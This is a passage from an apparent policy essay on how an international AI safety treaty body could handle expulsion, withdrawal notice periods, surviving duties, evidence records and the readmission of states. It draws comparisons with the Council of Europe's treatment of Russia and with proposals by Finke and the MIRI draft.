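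*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts institutions whose members share certain values with those open to any sovereign state, and puts WAICO, an emerging organisation led by China, in the second group. An institution open to all states has much less reason than a values-based one to expel a member that abandons those values, and it can admit a government that another institution has removed. An AI body that included a leading developer removed from another institution would be a serious competitor to that institution.

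It would make sense for a body meant to prevent accidents to expel members only for breaking its AI rules. Governments could punish an invasion through sanctions or other organisations, and keep inspectors in the aggressor's data centres. However, ministers would have to sit beside the representative of a government at war with one of them, and the victim might refuse. Suspending the aggressor's vote while keeping its duties in force would be a tolerable compromise.

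### How much notice to require

Existing treaties and recent proposals differ widely on how long a departing state should remain inside.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Terms for the leaving state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute of the Council of Europe | 3 to 15 months | Remains a member until the notice ends |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 6 months | Stays responsible for earlier acts |
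| Council of Europe AI convention | 3 to 4 months | No express rule on earlier acts |
| Finke | 4 months | May leave only in extraordinary circumstances |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Must help to certify that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards |

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a non-member that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest such facility so far took about four months to build, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one (a gigawatt is the output of a large power station) would take twelve. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke accepts that building times could fall and that monitoring chips worldwide could provide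 earlier warning.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, want barriers to withdrawal because they worry that if one country quits to race towards superintelligence, others may follow. During the twelve months before it leaves, a state must co-operate with checks intended to ensure that it cannot train or deploy dangerous systems afterwards. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the historical withdrawal provisions they could readily find.

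Of the two proposals, the short notice period protects a state that leaves for defensive reasons, while the long one protects the remaining members, since a leading developer already has data centres and could exceed the limit on its first day outside. Finke objects to strict conditions because a state with too little freedom to leave may break the agreement instead. Russia's conduct supports this. The Convention still bound Russia for six months after its expulsion, but within three months a new Russian law barred the authorities from enforcing the Court's latest judgments.

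A state that wanted to build superintelligence would be just as unlikely to help certify that it was unable to do so. The MIRI clause might still serve as a warning, because refusing the checks would reveal the state's intentions up to a year before its duties ended. A treaty could also combine the two periods, normally requiring twelve months but only four if the body's own monitoring confirmed that an outsider was building a large data centre.

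Leaving out an exit clause would not solve the problem. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But Finke thinks a state could plausibly claim a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI. Even a clear clause can lead to a dispute. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet North Korea built nuclear weapons.

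### Duties and records that survive the exit

An AI treaty should state whether the same cut-off date applies to expulsion and withdrawal, which the European Convention on Human Rights leaves unclear. It also needs a rule for activities that continue past that date. When a detention in Russia continued past the cut-off date, the Court could examine only the earlier part. Splitting a training run this way would be of little use, because a run can last for months and may be harmless until its final stages. The treaty could instead keep any run begun under its rules subject to them until the body has tested the finished model.

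Other duties could outlast membership without much burden on the departed state, such as preserving its logs, answering questions about earlier incidents and keeping other members' secrets. A hostile government might ignore these duties, as Russia ignored the Court, unless members could switch off its chips. Finke mentions proposals for such controls but does not assume that the controls will exist.

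The body should therefore collect its evidence while the state is still a member. Developers could deposit incident reports and test results every month, together with digital fingerprints of their models. These short codes, calculated from the model files, would let investigators confirm later that a model was the one they had tested. The body need not store the models, and doing so would make it an obvious target for thieves. Even the reports could reveal dangerous weaknesses, so some governments would resist handing them over. But investigators in the second Greek case had jurisdiction and no evidence, and an AI body that left all records with developers would risk the same result.

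### A seat without a vote

While Russia was suspended, it could still attend meetings about judgments against it, but it could not vote. An AI body could give similar access to a suspended member and more limited access to a state that had left. Engineers on both sides would keep a channel for warning each other about accidents, stolen models or systems acting outside human control.

A channel for contact with a departed state would be more useful to an AI body than to the Council of Europe, because an accident in that state could harm the other members. The channel should not include the benefits of membership, such as shared research or votes on the rules, or states would have less reason to stay. The departed state might also refuse to take part. Russian parliamentarians boycotted the Assembly rather than sit in it without votes, so the channel would work best if technical staff ran it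 and it did not depend on a political delegation.

### Written terms of return

The Council of Europe has published no conditions for Russia's return. An AI body could agree its conditions for return before any member leaves, while no government knows whether it will be the one applying. Inspectors should be able to check whether each condition has been met. A returning state might have to open its data centres, hand over records of the training runs it carried out while outside the body, submit its current models for testing and deal with any findings left open when it left.

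The order of reform and voting rights also matters. In 1996 Russia received its vote first and was supposed to reform afterwards. A returning AI state could accept inspections at once, attend meetings without a vote during the tests, and regain its vote only after passing them. Two-thirds of the members could make that final decision. If it instead required every party's agreement, as the AI convention does for inviting a new state, a single rival could keep out a leading developer that had met all the conditions.

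None of this can be put into practice soon. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their draft in July, they wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.
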